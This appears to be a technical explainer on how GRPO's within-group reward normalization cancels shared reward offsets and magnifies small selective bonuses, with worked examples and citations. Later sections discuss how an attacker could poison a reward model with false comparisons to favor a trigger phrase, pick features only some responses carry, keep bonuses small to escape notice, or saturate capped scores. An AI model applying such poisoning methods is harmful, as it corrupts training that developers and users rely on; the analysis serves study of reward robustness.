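# How GRPO's within-group reward normalization cancels or magnifies corrupted rewards

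## How does GRPO turn reward scores into training updates, and how can the scores be corrupted?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, used mostly on language models. It compares several of a model's responses to the same prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and it became widely known when the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1. GRPO normalizes the scores by subtracting the group's average from each one and then, in the standard version, dividing by the group's spread. Subtracting the average removes an error that all the responses share, but dividing by the spread can greatly magnify a tiny error that affects only some of them.

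### From a score to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution, so it will usually produce eight different responses if given the same question eight times. Reinforcement learning uses this variety to train the model. The training program samples responses to a batch of prompts, obtains a numerical score (the reward) for each response, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It then repeats the process with the adjusted model. Nobody gives the model a correct answer to copy. The score is the only information about quality used in training, so nothing else can correct an error in it.

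The quantity to maximize is the expected reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write its gradient as

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $R$ the reward, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response likelier. The reward sets how far to move, and a negative number reverses the direction.

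Raw rewards are poor multipliers for training updates. If a scorer gives every answer between 7 and 9 out of 10, training pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones, and favors the good ones only by pushing them slightly harder. With only a handful of samples, this is very noisy. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline from the reward. This leaves the gradient unchanged on average as long as the baseline does not depend on the response itself, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one and a constant multiplier therefore has no net effect. In the simplest case, the reward minus the baseline is the advantage, the number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a response.

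Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on, gets its baseline from a second neural network that learns to predict the reward from a partly written response. Shao and colleagues objected to the computing resources this requires, since the second network is typically about as large as the model being trained. It is also hard to make the network's predictions accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. GRPO drops the network and uses the group's average score as the baseline.

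### The GRPO formula

For one prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Subtracting the group baseline $\bar r$ turns a score into a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same prompt. Dividing by the group standard deviation $\sigma$ puts the comparisons from different prompts on one scale, so a prompt with scores from 0 to 100 does not outweigh one with scores from 0 to 1. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* omits it, and the open-source training library verl sets it to one millionth.

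Take a mathematics question with four responses, one right (score 1) and three wrong (score 0). The mean is 0.25, so the deviations are 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Their squares add up to 0.75. A quarter of that is 0.1875, and the square root gives σ = 0.433. The right answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group. (Some code, verl's included, divides the squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which gives σ = 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. At a fixed group size this is only a constant factor; σ here means the version with $G$.)

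When answers are scored only as right or wrong, σ equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of right answers in the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe σ as a measure of disagreement, largest when the answers split evenly and zero when they are all right or all wrong. When σ is zero, every advantage is also zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

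GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes this as the theoretical drawback of giving up PPO's second network, which can assign credit token by token. If a correct solution contains an irrelevant aside, GRPO raises the probability of the aside along with that of the algebra. Over many samples, this increase cancels out as long as the aside is no more common in high-scoring responses than in low-scoring ones. But if the scorer gives higher scores to responses that contain the aside, training keeps reinforcing it.

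The group baseline $\bar r$ includes the response's own score, which breaks the rule that the baseline should not depend on the response. Han and Hu show that this is harmless, because the result is $(G-1)/G$ times what a baseline excluding that response would give, and the learning rate absorbs this constant factor. But the divisor σ changes from prompt to prompt, so no single learning rate can absorb it.

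GRPO also restrains updates in two ways, through clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a fixed band. In an example from Hugging Face's online course, a ratio of 1.8 counts as only 1.2. The KL penalty grows as the model's output probabilities drift away from those of a reference copy. Neither depends on whether a score is correct, and both may be inactive in practice. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a popular implementation, gives a default KL penalty of zero and a default of one update per round of sampling, which leaves clipping with no effect. Shao and colleagues also made one update per round, with 64 responses to each question, but they kept a KL penalty (coefficient 0.04). Their model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

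### Two other ways to scale the advantage

The division by σ soon drew criticism. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because σ is small there. They proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the divisor. Dr. GRPO also drops a separate division by response length, which has nothing to do with the scores. The part that concerns scores is mean-only normalization:

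$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Its drawback, as Hugging Face warns, is that the size of the update now depends on the scale of the reward. A developer who switches to a scorer with a range ten times wider gets advantages ten times larger.

Batch-level scaling is a compromise. It subtracts the mean of the group but divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch of prompts:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_{\text{batch}} + \varepsilon}$$

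Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, recommended this combination after experiments on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The same paper uses the name "batch-level normalization" for a different rule that subtracts the batch mean instead of the group mean. Under that rule, every response to a hard prompt can end up with a negative advantage. Implementations also differ in which values they use to compute σ_batch. The formula on the *REINFORCE++* page of the documentation for Swift, another training library, uses the original rewards, so differences between easy and hard prompts increase σ_batch. The nearest equivalent in verl subtracts the group means first, which removes those differences.

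A batch of two prompts is enough to compare the three rules. Prompt A is the group above, with one right answer in four, and prompt B has two right answers in four. The standard deviation of all eight raw scores is 0.484.

| Rule | Prompt A: right / wrong | Prompt B: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 / −0.58 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| Mean-only | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.50 / −0.50 |
| Batch-level | 1.55 / −0.52 | 1.03 / −1.03 |

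The last two rows differ only by a constant factor, with each batch-level advantage 2.07 times the mean-only one. Only standard GRPO changes the weight of prompt A relative to prompt B. The effect is mild here because the scores in both groups are well spread out. It is larger in an example from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), where a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a group with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 end up with advantages of similar size.

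*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), however, proves that dividing by each prompt's σ gives better convergence guarantees than subtracting the mean alone, in an idealized model with exact gradients and some further assumptions. The benefit is expected while the prompts in play still differ a lot from each other, with little benefit once only a few similar ones remain. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, Mistral compared scaling by group, scaling by minibatch and no normalization, and found no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of response length. It chose minibatch scaling anyway, to avoid overweighting very easy and very hard questions. These results don't show what happens when the scores are corrupted, where the divisor may make a large difference even if it makes little with an accurate scorer.

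### Reward models and verifiers

Scores come from reward models or verifiers. A reward model is trained, usually on human preferences between pairs of responses, to give a response a numerical score. A verifier is a program or model that marks a response right or wrong. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two typical verifiers, a rule that compares the number in a marked box with the known answer and a compiler that runs submitted code against test cases. It also describes a model that judges whether a free-form answer matches a reference. The report classifies this model as a reward model, but it is a verifier by the definition used here. For creative writing, which has no reference answer, DeepSeek used a reward model in the ordinary sense.

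Developers run GRPO with both learned reward models and verifiers. Shao and colleagues used a learned reward model even for mathematics. R1 is better known for its verifiers. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, divides these into accuracy rewards and format rewards. A format reward is a common example of a shaping term, a small extra reward added to the main one. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes two reward models for general questions: one for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 preference pairs, and one for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe.

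Verifiers and reward models fail in different ways. A verifier returns 0 or 1, so exact ties are common and any error changes the score by a whole point. A reward model returns a decimal number, so even equally good responses usually get slightly different scores. If it learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, its scores also have no fixed zero, because adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave those comparisons unchanged. Shao and colleagues gave this comparative training as a reason why scoring within a group suits reward models.

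Verifiers are generally considered more reliable than reward models. The *DeepSeek-V3* report calls rule-based checking resistant to manipulation, and Liu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, arguing that a rule, unlike a reward model, does not lose accuracy as the trained model changes. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, citing answer-matching programs that reject correct fractions written in an equivalent form and language-model judges that accept wrong solutions because they contain phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step."

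### Four parts of a corrupted score

El Mansouri and colleagues treat the observed reward as a corrupted reading of a true reward that nobody observes directly. For the study of normalization it helps to split the corruption according to which responses in the group share it:

$$r_i = c_i + b + \delta t_i + u_i$$

The clean reward $c_i$ is the score that the response would get if nothing had corrupted it.

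The shared offset $b$ is the same for every response to the prompt. For example, a reward model might rate any answer to a cooking question half a point higher than an equally good answer to a tax question. Since $b$ is in every score and also in the group's mean, it cancels when GRPO subtracts that mean from each score.

The selective bonus $\delta$ goes only to carriers, the responses with a certain feature. Carriers have $t_i = 1$, all other responses have $t_i = 0$, and $q$ is the share of carriers in the group. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental selective bonus. It traces the growing habit of OpenAI's models of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, that reward tended to favor outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" over outputs for the same problem without them. After the launch of GPT-5.1,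 use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The post is evidence that such bonuses arise in practice, but it does not name the training algorithm, so it is not evidence about GRPO.

The last term, $u_i$, is noise that affects each response independently. For example, a language-model judge may give the same essay a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Human labels also contain noise. Shao and colleagues estimated that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K were wrong, even though trained annotators had labeled the dataset carefully. A reward model trained on such labels may turn part of the random error into a consistent bias, and that part then belongs in $\delta$.

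In the group with one right answer in four, an offset of 0.5, a bonus of 0.2 for the second response, and noise of 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.04 together change the clean scores from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 1.53, 0.69, 0.52 and 0.46. The training program receives only these four numbers, so it cannot distinguish the second response from a wrong answer that really is a bit better than the other two.

The additive form fits reward models better than it fits verifiers. When scores are either 0 or 1, a mistake can only lower the score of a right answer or raise the score of a wrong one, so the error depends on $c_i$. For example, the program that rejects equivalent fractions in effect adds a negative $\delta$ to responses that write the answer in an unexpected form, but only when the answer is right.

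GRPO's formula treats deberate and accidental reward errors the same way. An attacker can poison a reward model by adding false comparisons to its training data, so that it learns to favor a chosen phrase. If the resulting bonus is 0.2, it has the same effect on a given update as an accidental bonus of 0.2. Accidental errors depend on whatever quirks the data happened to contain, whereas an attacker can look for a feature that some but not all responses in a group will have, and can keep the bonus small enough to escape notice. El Mansouri and colleagues list adversarial manipulation as a source of reward noise, along with inconsistent labelers and imperfect reward models. But their mathematical model flips right and wrong marks at random, at rates that depend on the prompt and on whether the answer is right. This describes a careless grader reasonably well, but it fits an attacker less well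 because an attacker's errors all favor the same feature.

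## Which corruptions does normalization cancel?

A reward model that adds the same amount $b$ to the score of every response to a prompt has no effect on GRPO's advantages. Write the corrupted scores as $r_i' = r_i + b$. The group mean also rises by $b$, so the deviations from it stay the same, and σ depends only on those deviations:

$$r_i' - \bar r' = (r_i + b) - (\bar r + b) = r_i - \bar r$$

$$\sigma' = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\textstyle\sum_j (r_j' - \bar r')^2} = \sigma, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad A_i' = A_i$$

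An offset added to every reward in a group cancels, whatever its size or sign, even if it differs from one prompt to the next. For example, adding 5 to every score in the group 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 6, 5, 5, 5, with a mean of 5.25. The deviations (0.75 and −0.25), σ (0.433) and the advantages (1.73 and −0.58) stay the same.

The first line of the proof is enough for mean-only normalization. With batch-level scaling, the result depends on how the software computes σ_batch. In the earlier batch of two prompts, where A had one right answer in four and B had two, adding 5 to all of A's scores raises σ_batch from 0.484 to 2.42 if the software computes it from the raw scores. Every advantage in the batch, including B's, then shrinks to a fifth of its size. The advantages keep their proportions, but any KL penalty becomes five times as large relative to them. Subtracting the group means before computing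 σ_batch avoids the problem.

### Multiplying all of a prompt's scores

Dividing by σ also cancels a change of scale. If a corruption multiplies every score for a prompt by the same positive factor $a$, the deviations and σ both grow by that factor:

$$\frac{a r_i - a\bar r}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Doubling the scores 1, 0, 0, 0 doubles σ to 0.866, and the right answer's advantage is 1.5/0.866 = 1.73, as before. The small constant ε spoils the cancellation slightly, but this matters only when σ is tiny. Under mean-only normalization, the advantages become 1.5 and −0.5, twice what they were. With this rule, a corrupted reward model that stretched its scores tenfold on one topic would make prompts on that topic count ten times as much. A negative factor reverses the sign of every advantage under either rule, so it doesn't cancel.

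In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked both cancellations in working code. They took fixed groups of responses, replaced each reward $r$ with $ar + b$, with $a$ between 0.5 and 3 and $b$ between −2 and 1, and compared the resulting updates with the originals. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.9995, and they attributed the remaining difference to numerical error. The test confirms the algebra but involved no attack and no further training.

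Normalization can also cancel a signal that researchers want. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives a factor that multiplies each prompt's right-or-wrong rewards so that hard prompts count for more. The paper shows that standard GRPO cancels this factor completely, but that it survives if one drops the division by σ or applies the factor after dividing. A signal cancels exactly only if it adds the same amount to all the rewards in a group, multiplies them all by the same positive factor, or does both. *ExpThink* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, therefore goes too far in claiming that normalization cancels "whatever difficulty signal" a developer puts into the reward. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) describes a similar distortion when a developer adds a penalty whose weight varies by prompt. Because the weight also scales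 the penalty's spread, dividing by σ counteracts it, and cancels it entirely when the penalty is the only thing that separates the responses.

Batch-level scaling falls between the other two rules, since it cancels a change of scale only if the change affects the whole batch:

| Corruption | Standard GRPO | Mean-only | Batch-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount added to all scores for one prompt | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels if σ_batch uses centered scores |
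| All scores for one prompt multiplied by the same positive factor | Cancels | Remains | Remains, in the prompt's relative weight |
| All scores in the batch multiplied by the same positive factor | Cancels | Remains | Cancels |

### What subtracting the mean achieves

A shared offset would do no harm on average even if GRPO subtracted nothing, for the same reason that a constant baseline does none: the probabilities of all responses add up to one. For a fixed prompt, the offset's expected contribution to the gradient is

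$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step uses $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. The offset doesn't bias the direction of the update, so the benefit of subtracting the group mean is lower variance.

Subtracting the mean score can greatly reduce the number of samples that training needs. Suppose a model can give only two answers, with a probability of 1/4 for the right one, and has a single parameter, the log-odds of the right answer. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for the wrong one. With scores of 1 and 0, a single sample gives a gradient estimate of either 0.75 or 0, with an average of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If 10 is added to both scores, the estimate becomes either 8.25 or −2.5. The average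 is still 0.1875, but the standard deviation rises to 4.65, so training would need about 205 times as many samples for the same precision. Subtracting the true mean, 10.25, lowers the standard deviation to 0.22.

In this example, about 32% of groups of four contain only wrong answers. Without a baseline, each of those groups would strongly reinforce the wrong answer, and groups with right answers would offset this only over many updates.

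Matrenok and colleagues reach the same conclusion by analyzing the optimal policy. With a KL penalty of strength β, this policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(R/\beta)$. An offset multiplies all these products by the same number, which cancels when they are scaled to add up to one. Multiplying the rewards by $a$ does change the optimal policy, because it has the same effect as dividing β by $a$.

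### Other baselines

Noise remains when the baseline doesn't remove the offset. Han and Hu show that if a constant baseline differs from the prompt's true mean reward by $m$, the variance contains a term proportional to $m^2$. When $m$ is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the added variance.

PPO's critic can absorb an offset because it learns to predict the corrupted reward. But it first needs enough examples to learn which prompts get the offset, and an attacker's trigger phrase might be rare. Until then, the critic's error makes the gradient noisier without biasing it, as Venkatraman and colleagues explain, provided that the advantage uses the full observed reward and not the critic's predictions of later reward. In GRPO, the group mean contains the offset the first time a triggered prompt appears.

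The group mean has its own drawback, because a handful of responses gives only a rough estimate of the true mean. Han and Hu show that a baseline equal to the true mean would lower the variance by a further term of order $1/G^2$. With ordinary rewards, neither the group mean nor a standard critic is always better. In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, the critic beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, with eight responses per prompt. It did slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, with four responses per prompt.

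Subtracting the mean of the whole batch handles offsets worse. In the two-prompt batch with 5 added to A's scores, the batch mean is 2.875. All four answers to A get positive advantages (3.13 for the right one and 2.13 for the wrong ones), and all four answers to B get negative ones (−1.88 for the right ones and −2.88 for the wrong ones). The update therefore pushes three wrong answers to A up and two right answers to B down. These errors also average out over many batches, but they make the updates much noisier.

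The leave-one-out baseline, the mean of the other $G-1$ scores, changes each advantage only by the constant factor mentioned earlier:

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The group-mean advantage is therefore $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage. For the scores 1, 0, 0, 0, the leave-one-out advantages are 1 and −0.33, and the group-mean advantages are three quarters of those, 0.75 and −0.25. With 64 responses the factor is 0.98. Adding the same offset to every score in the group changes neither advantage. *CORD* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the leave-one-out advantage, without dividing by σ, to train a small policy that chooses the order in which a language model fills in the words of its response. These advantages are also zero when all the responses to a prompt score the same.

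Dividing by σ makes the relation to the true gradient less exact, since σ also depends on the sampled responses. According to *SocialRL* (2026), GRPO's update for a single prompt approaches the true gradient direction as the group grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. Its length is off by a factor of one over the true standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. Because this factor differs between prompts, the update summed over a batch generally points in a somewhat different direction from the gradient of the expected reward, even with clean scores.

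*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports another bias, which depends on prompt difficulty. Training keeps only the groups whose scores differ. In those groups, right answers to hard prompts get smaller advantages on average than they should, and dividing by σ does not remove this bias. A shared offset neither causes nor changes it. The discarded groups would have had zero advantages anyway, so discarding them changes how much a prompt counts but not the average direction of its update.

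### When a shared offset is not neutral

The zero-expectation argument has two conditions that real training can violate. One is that the responses come from the model being trained, or that the software fully corrects for the difference. Many systems generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two programs give slightly different probabilities. The usual correction weights each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities, but developers often cap these ratios to keep a few samples from dominating. Han and Hu show that with capped ratios, a constant added to the reward no longer averages out of the gradient. Subtracting the group mean cancels the constant, which in this setting removes a bias as well as noise.

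The other condition is that the offset does not depend on which responses the model produced. A judge might read all four responses together and add half a point to every score if at least one contains a certain phrase. Every response in the group gets the same offset, but a response with the phrase makes the offset more likely. Without a baseline, training would therefore reinforce the phrase, but subtracting the group mean cancels the bonus exactly. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any reward shared by the whole group and treats it as a defect. For example, if a developer tries to encourage varied attempts by giving every response a point whenever at least one is right, that point has no effect on GRPO training.

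### A bonus that disappeared in video models

*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful signal that normalization can remove. The signal comes from T-GRPO, an earlier method meant to make video models pay attention to the order of events. In the paper's reproduction of T-GRPO, the model answers each question eight times from the original video and eight times from a copy with shuffled frames. Each right answer in the original group gets a bonus of 0.3 if that group is at least as accurate as the shuffled one.

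Right answers now score 1.3 and wrong ones still score 0, which is the same as multiplying every score by 1.3. For a bonus of $C$ and right-or-wrong scores $c_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(1+C)(c_i - \bar c)}{(1+C)\,\sigma_c + \varepsilon} \approx \frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

A bonus of 0.3 for right answers changes the group 1, 0, 0, 0 to 1.3, 0, 0, 0. The mean is now 0.325 and σ is 0.563, so the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. Mean-only normalization would have kept the bonus, with advantages of 0.975 and −0.325 instead of 0.75 and −0.25. Although the bonus is selective, it cancels because every right answer and no wrong answer receives it, which only widens the existing gap between their rewards.

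The experimental evidence is less clear than the algebra. When Du and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the T-GRPO bonus stayed low and fairly flat during training, as expected if it had no influence. But a flat curve can have other causes, and T-GRPO still did somewhat better than plain GRPO. On a test that requires correct answers to the same question about two contrasting videos, the smaller model scored 49.8% with T-GRPO and 48.2% with GRPO, and the larger model scored 54.5% with T-GRPO and 52.4% with GRPO. If the bonus had cancelled completely in every group, the two methods would have differed only by chance.

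One possible explanation is the format reward, which the derivation leaves out. If some wrong answers follow the required format and some right ones don't, the bonus makes correctness count for more relative to format, and normalization doesn't remove that change. Du and colleagues say that not every reward of this type cancels. ArrowRL, another method they compare, uses the model's answer to the reversed video. If that answer is wrong for the original video, ArrowRL gives a bonus to answers that differ from it. With two answer options, only the right answers get the bonus, so it cancels, but with four, some wrong answers get it too, and it generally doesn't cancel.

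The paper's own method trains on the original and the altered video together and normalizes both groups' rewards with one shared σ, so a group's bonus is no longer scaled away by that group's own σ. The method reached 54.8% with the smaller model. That gain can't be credited to the normalization alone, because the method also learns directly from the altered videos.

### What this means for a poisoned reward model

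Suppose an attacker trains a reward model to give higher scores whenever the prompt contains a trigger phrase. If it raises every score for that prompt by the same amount, GRPO makes the same update as it would with the clean reward model. The average reward in the training log would rise, which might make the poisoning look serious to anyone monitoring the run, even though it would not affect the trained model.

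A corruption affects GRPO only if it changes the rewards of responses to the same prompt by different amounts. If a share $q$ of the responses in a group receive a bonus $\delta$, the group mean rises by $\delta q$. Relative to the mean, the responses with the bonus therefore gain $\delta(1-q)$ and the others lose $\delta q$. The bonus has no effect if no response receives it, or if all of them do, since it is then a shared offset and each response gains $\delta(1-1) = 0$.

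A corrupted reward might add 0.2 to any response that uses the word "certainly." If all four responses in a group with original rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 use it, the scores become 1.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and the advantages don't change. If only one of the wrong answers uses it, the scores become 1, 0.2, 0, 0. That answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to −0.24, while the other two wrong answers fall to −0.73. The effect of the attack therefore depends on how often the model already uses the word. Once every response uses it, the bonus no longer changes the advantages, but the model keeps what it has learned, and an occasional response without the word would still get a lower advantage than it would without the bonus.

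*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the same result for a shaping term used to train language-model agents, which drops out of the advantage when its values become practically equal across the group. The paper also shows that the group can contain more scores than attempts. In the implementation it studies, each step an agent takes is a separate sample, so four attempts of up to 50 steps each form a pool of up to 200 scores. A bonus that all four attempts earn at their last step doesn't cancel, because the earlier steps in the pool don't receive it.

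### Capped scores

The cancellation also fails if the scoring system changes the scores unevenly after adding the offset. As Matrenok and colleagues note, subtracting the mean and dividing by σ removes only shifts and rescalings. Many scoring systems have a maximum score, and an offset can push the best responses into it. Here an offset of 0.5 meets a cap of 1:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
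|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Clean advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Score with offset and cap | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Resulting advantage | −1.63 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Training no longer favors the best response over the second best, and it no longer discourages response 2, which is below average. Mean-only normalization has the same problem, with advantages of −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. A smooth limit also distorts the comparison. If a sigmoid squeezes raw scores of −1, 0 and 1 into the range from 0 to 1, the middle response has an advantage of zero. Adding 3 to the raw scores before applying the sigmoid raises that advantage to 0.33.

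With an offset of 0.8, all four capped scores equal 1, so every advantage is zero. An attacker could use this to stop the model from learning on triggered prompts, but not to teach it a particular behavior. A right-or-wrong verifier can't score an answer above 1, so a shared upward error can only take this form. If the verifier accepts every answer to a triggered prompt, the scores 1, 0, 0, 0 become 1, 1, 1, 1, and training no longer corrects the three wrong answers.

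## What does dividing by the standard deviation do to small and to very large corrupted differences?

When GRPO compares two responses to the same prompt, the group mean cancels and only the divisor is left. Ignoring ε for now, the two advantages differ by

$$A_i - A_j = \frac{r_i - r_j}{\sigma}$$

The effect of a corrupted difference of 0.01 on training therefore depends on how much the other scores in the group vary. If they are nearly equal, σ is tiny and dividing by it turns 0.01 into a large difference in advantage. A single enormous score makes σ enormous, which shrinks even the difference in advantage between a right and a wrong answer to almost zero.

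### A small bonus in a tied group

Suppose that every response in a group has the same clean reward $c$, and that a share $q$ of them are carriers, which receive a selective bonus $\delta$. The mean is $c + \delta q$, so carriers are $\delta(1-q)$ above it and the other responses are $\delta q$ below it. The variance is

$$\sigma^2 = q\,[\delta(1-q)]^2 + (1-q)\,[\delta q]^2 = \delta^2 q(1-q)$$

For a positive bonus, dividing each deviation by σ gives

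$$A_{\text{carrier}} = \frac{\delta(1-q)}{\delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

The size of the bonus δ does not affect the advantages, but a negative δ reverses both signs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves the same two formulas for ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, with the share of right answers in place of $q$. A tied group with a corrupted bonus therefore gets exactly the advantages that GRPO would compute if the carriers were right and all the other responses were wrong.

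In a group of eight responses where seven score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the standard deviation σ is 0.0033. The response that scored 0.71 gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, a gap of 3.02. Subtracting the mean without dividing by σ would give advantages of 0.00875 and −0.00125, which are about 302 times smaller.

The same bonus has very little effect in a mixed group. Suppose four answers are right, four are wrong, and one of the right answers gets an extra 0.01. Its advantage is 1.015, while the other three right answers get 0.995 and the wrong ones get −1.000. The bonus therefore creates a gap of about 0.02 between that answer and the other right ones, roughly 1/150 of the gap it creates in the tied group.

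The number of carriers changes the advantages, but much less than one might expect:

| Carriers out of 8 | Each carrier | Each other response | Gap | All carriers added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 2.31 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 | 2.65 |

A response gets the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group with the feature, but the total push toward the feature is greatest when half the responses have it. Once most responses have the feature, the update works mainly by making the few without it less likely. Training also can't reinforce a very rare feature until it appears in a group. If the model produces a phrase in 1% of its responses, only about 8% of groups of eight contain it.

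A lone carrier of the feature gets a larger advantage in a larger group. With 16 responses, its advantage is √15, or 3.87, compared with 1 for each carrier when half the group has the feature. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates these two values for correct answers and adds that clipping hardly reduces the difference, because it doesn't change the advantage itself. But GRPO averages over the group, so each response has less weight in a larger group. A lone carrier's advantage divided by the group size is 0.33 for 8 responses and 0.12 for 64.

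### Why right-or-wrong scores limit the magnification

Division also magnifies uncorrupted differences, but by much less. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division shrinks the advantage of a single right answer among eight by nearly a factor of 3. The factor for the 0.01 bonus was 302. In general, the factor is 1/σ. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't produce a small nonzero σ unless the group is very large. In a group of eight, σ is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5.

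That range is a factor of 1.51, the figure in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies language models that recommend lists of items. The paper compares a right-or-wrong reward with one equal to the share of responders who named an item. If only one list in the group hits an item, the fractional reward gives that list the same advantage whether 1 of 40 responders named the item or all 40 did, so division magnifies the smaller reward 40 times as much as the larger one. The paper describes this as a worst case, not a typical outcome, and a 2-billion-parameter model trained normally with the fractional reward once the researchers controlled the length of the lists.

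Shaping terms reintroduce fractional scores even when the main reward comes from a verifier. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) considers a group in which every answer is wrong and a length penalty spreads the scores between −0.30 and −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.09, produces advantages from about −1.4 to 1.4, as large as those in a group with real successes and failures. Yu calls these "phantom advantages". Without the division, they would range from −0.12 to 0.12.

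Division by σ cancels the weight on such a term in a tied group, so a small weight doesn't make the term safe. *APR* (2026) derives this for a length penalty when all the answers are equally correct, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* derives it for a bonus that rewards an agent for predicting its next observation, in groups where every attempt fails. The agents in the second paper also receive a penalty for invalid actions, so the bonus's weight cancels only if differences in the bonus dominate the group. If differences in the penalty dominate, the advantages depend on the penalty and the bonus hardly matters. The weight affects the result only when the two kinds of difference are of similar size.

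The experiments in the same paper fit this. In three training runs, with weights that spanned a factor of ten, the magnified advantages reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend. All three runs collapsed. Advantages could get that large because the software pools up to 200 steps, which raises the limit under its formula to about 14, compared with 1.5 for a group of four.

### How small can the bonus be?

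The constant ε in the divisor limits how much very small differences are magnified. Dividing by σ + ε instead of σ multiplies every advantage by σ/(σ + ε), which halves it when σ equals ε. With verl's ε of one millionth and one response in eight carrying the bonus, this happens at a bonus of about 0.000003.

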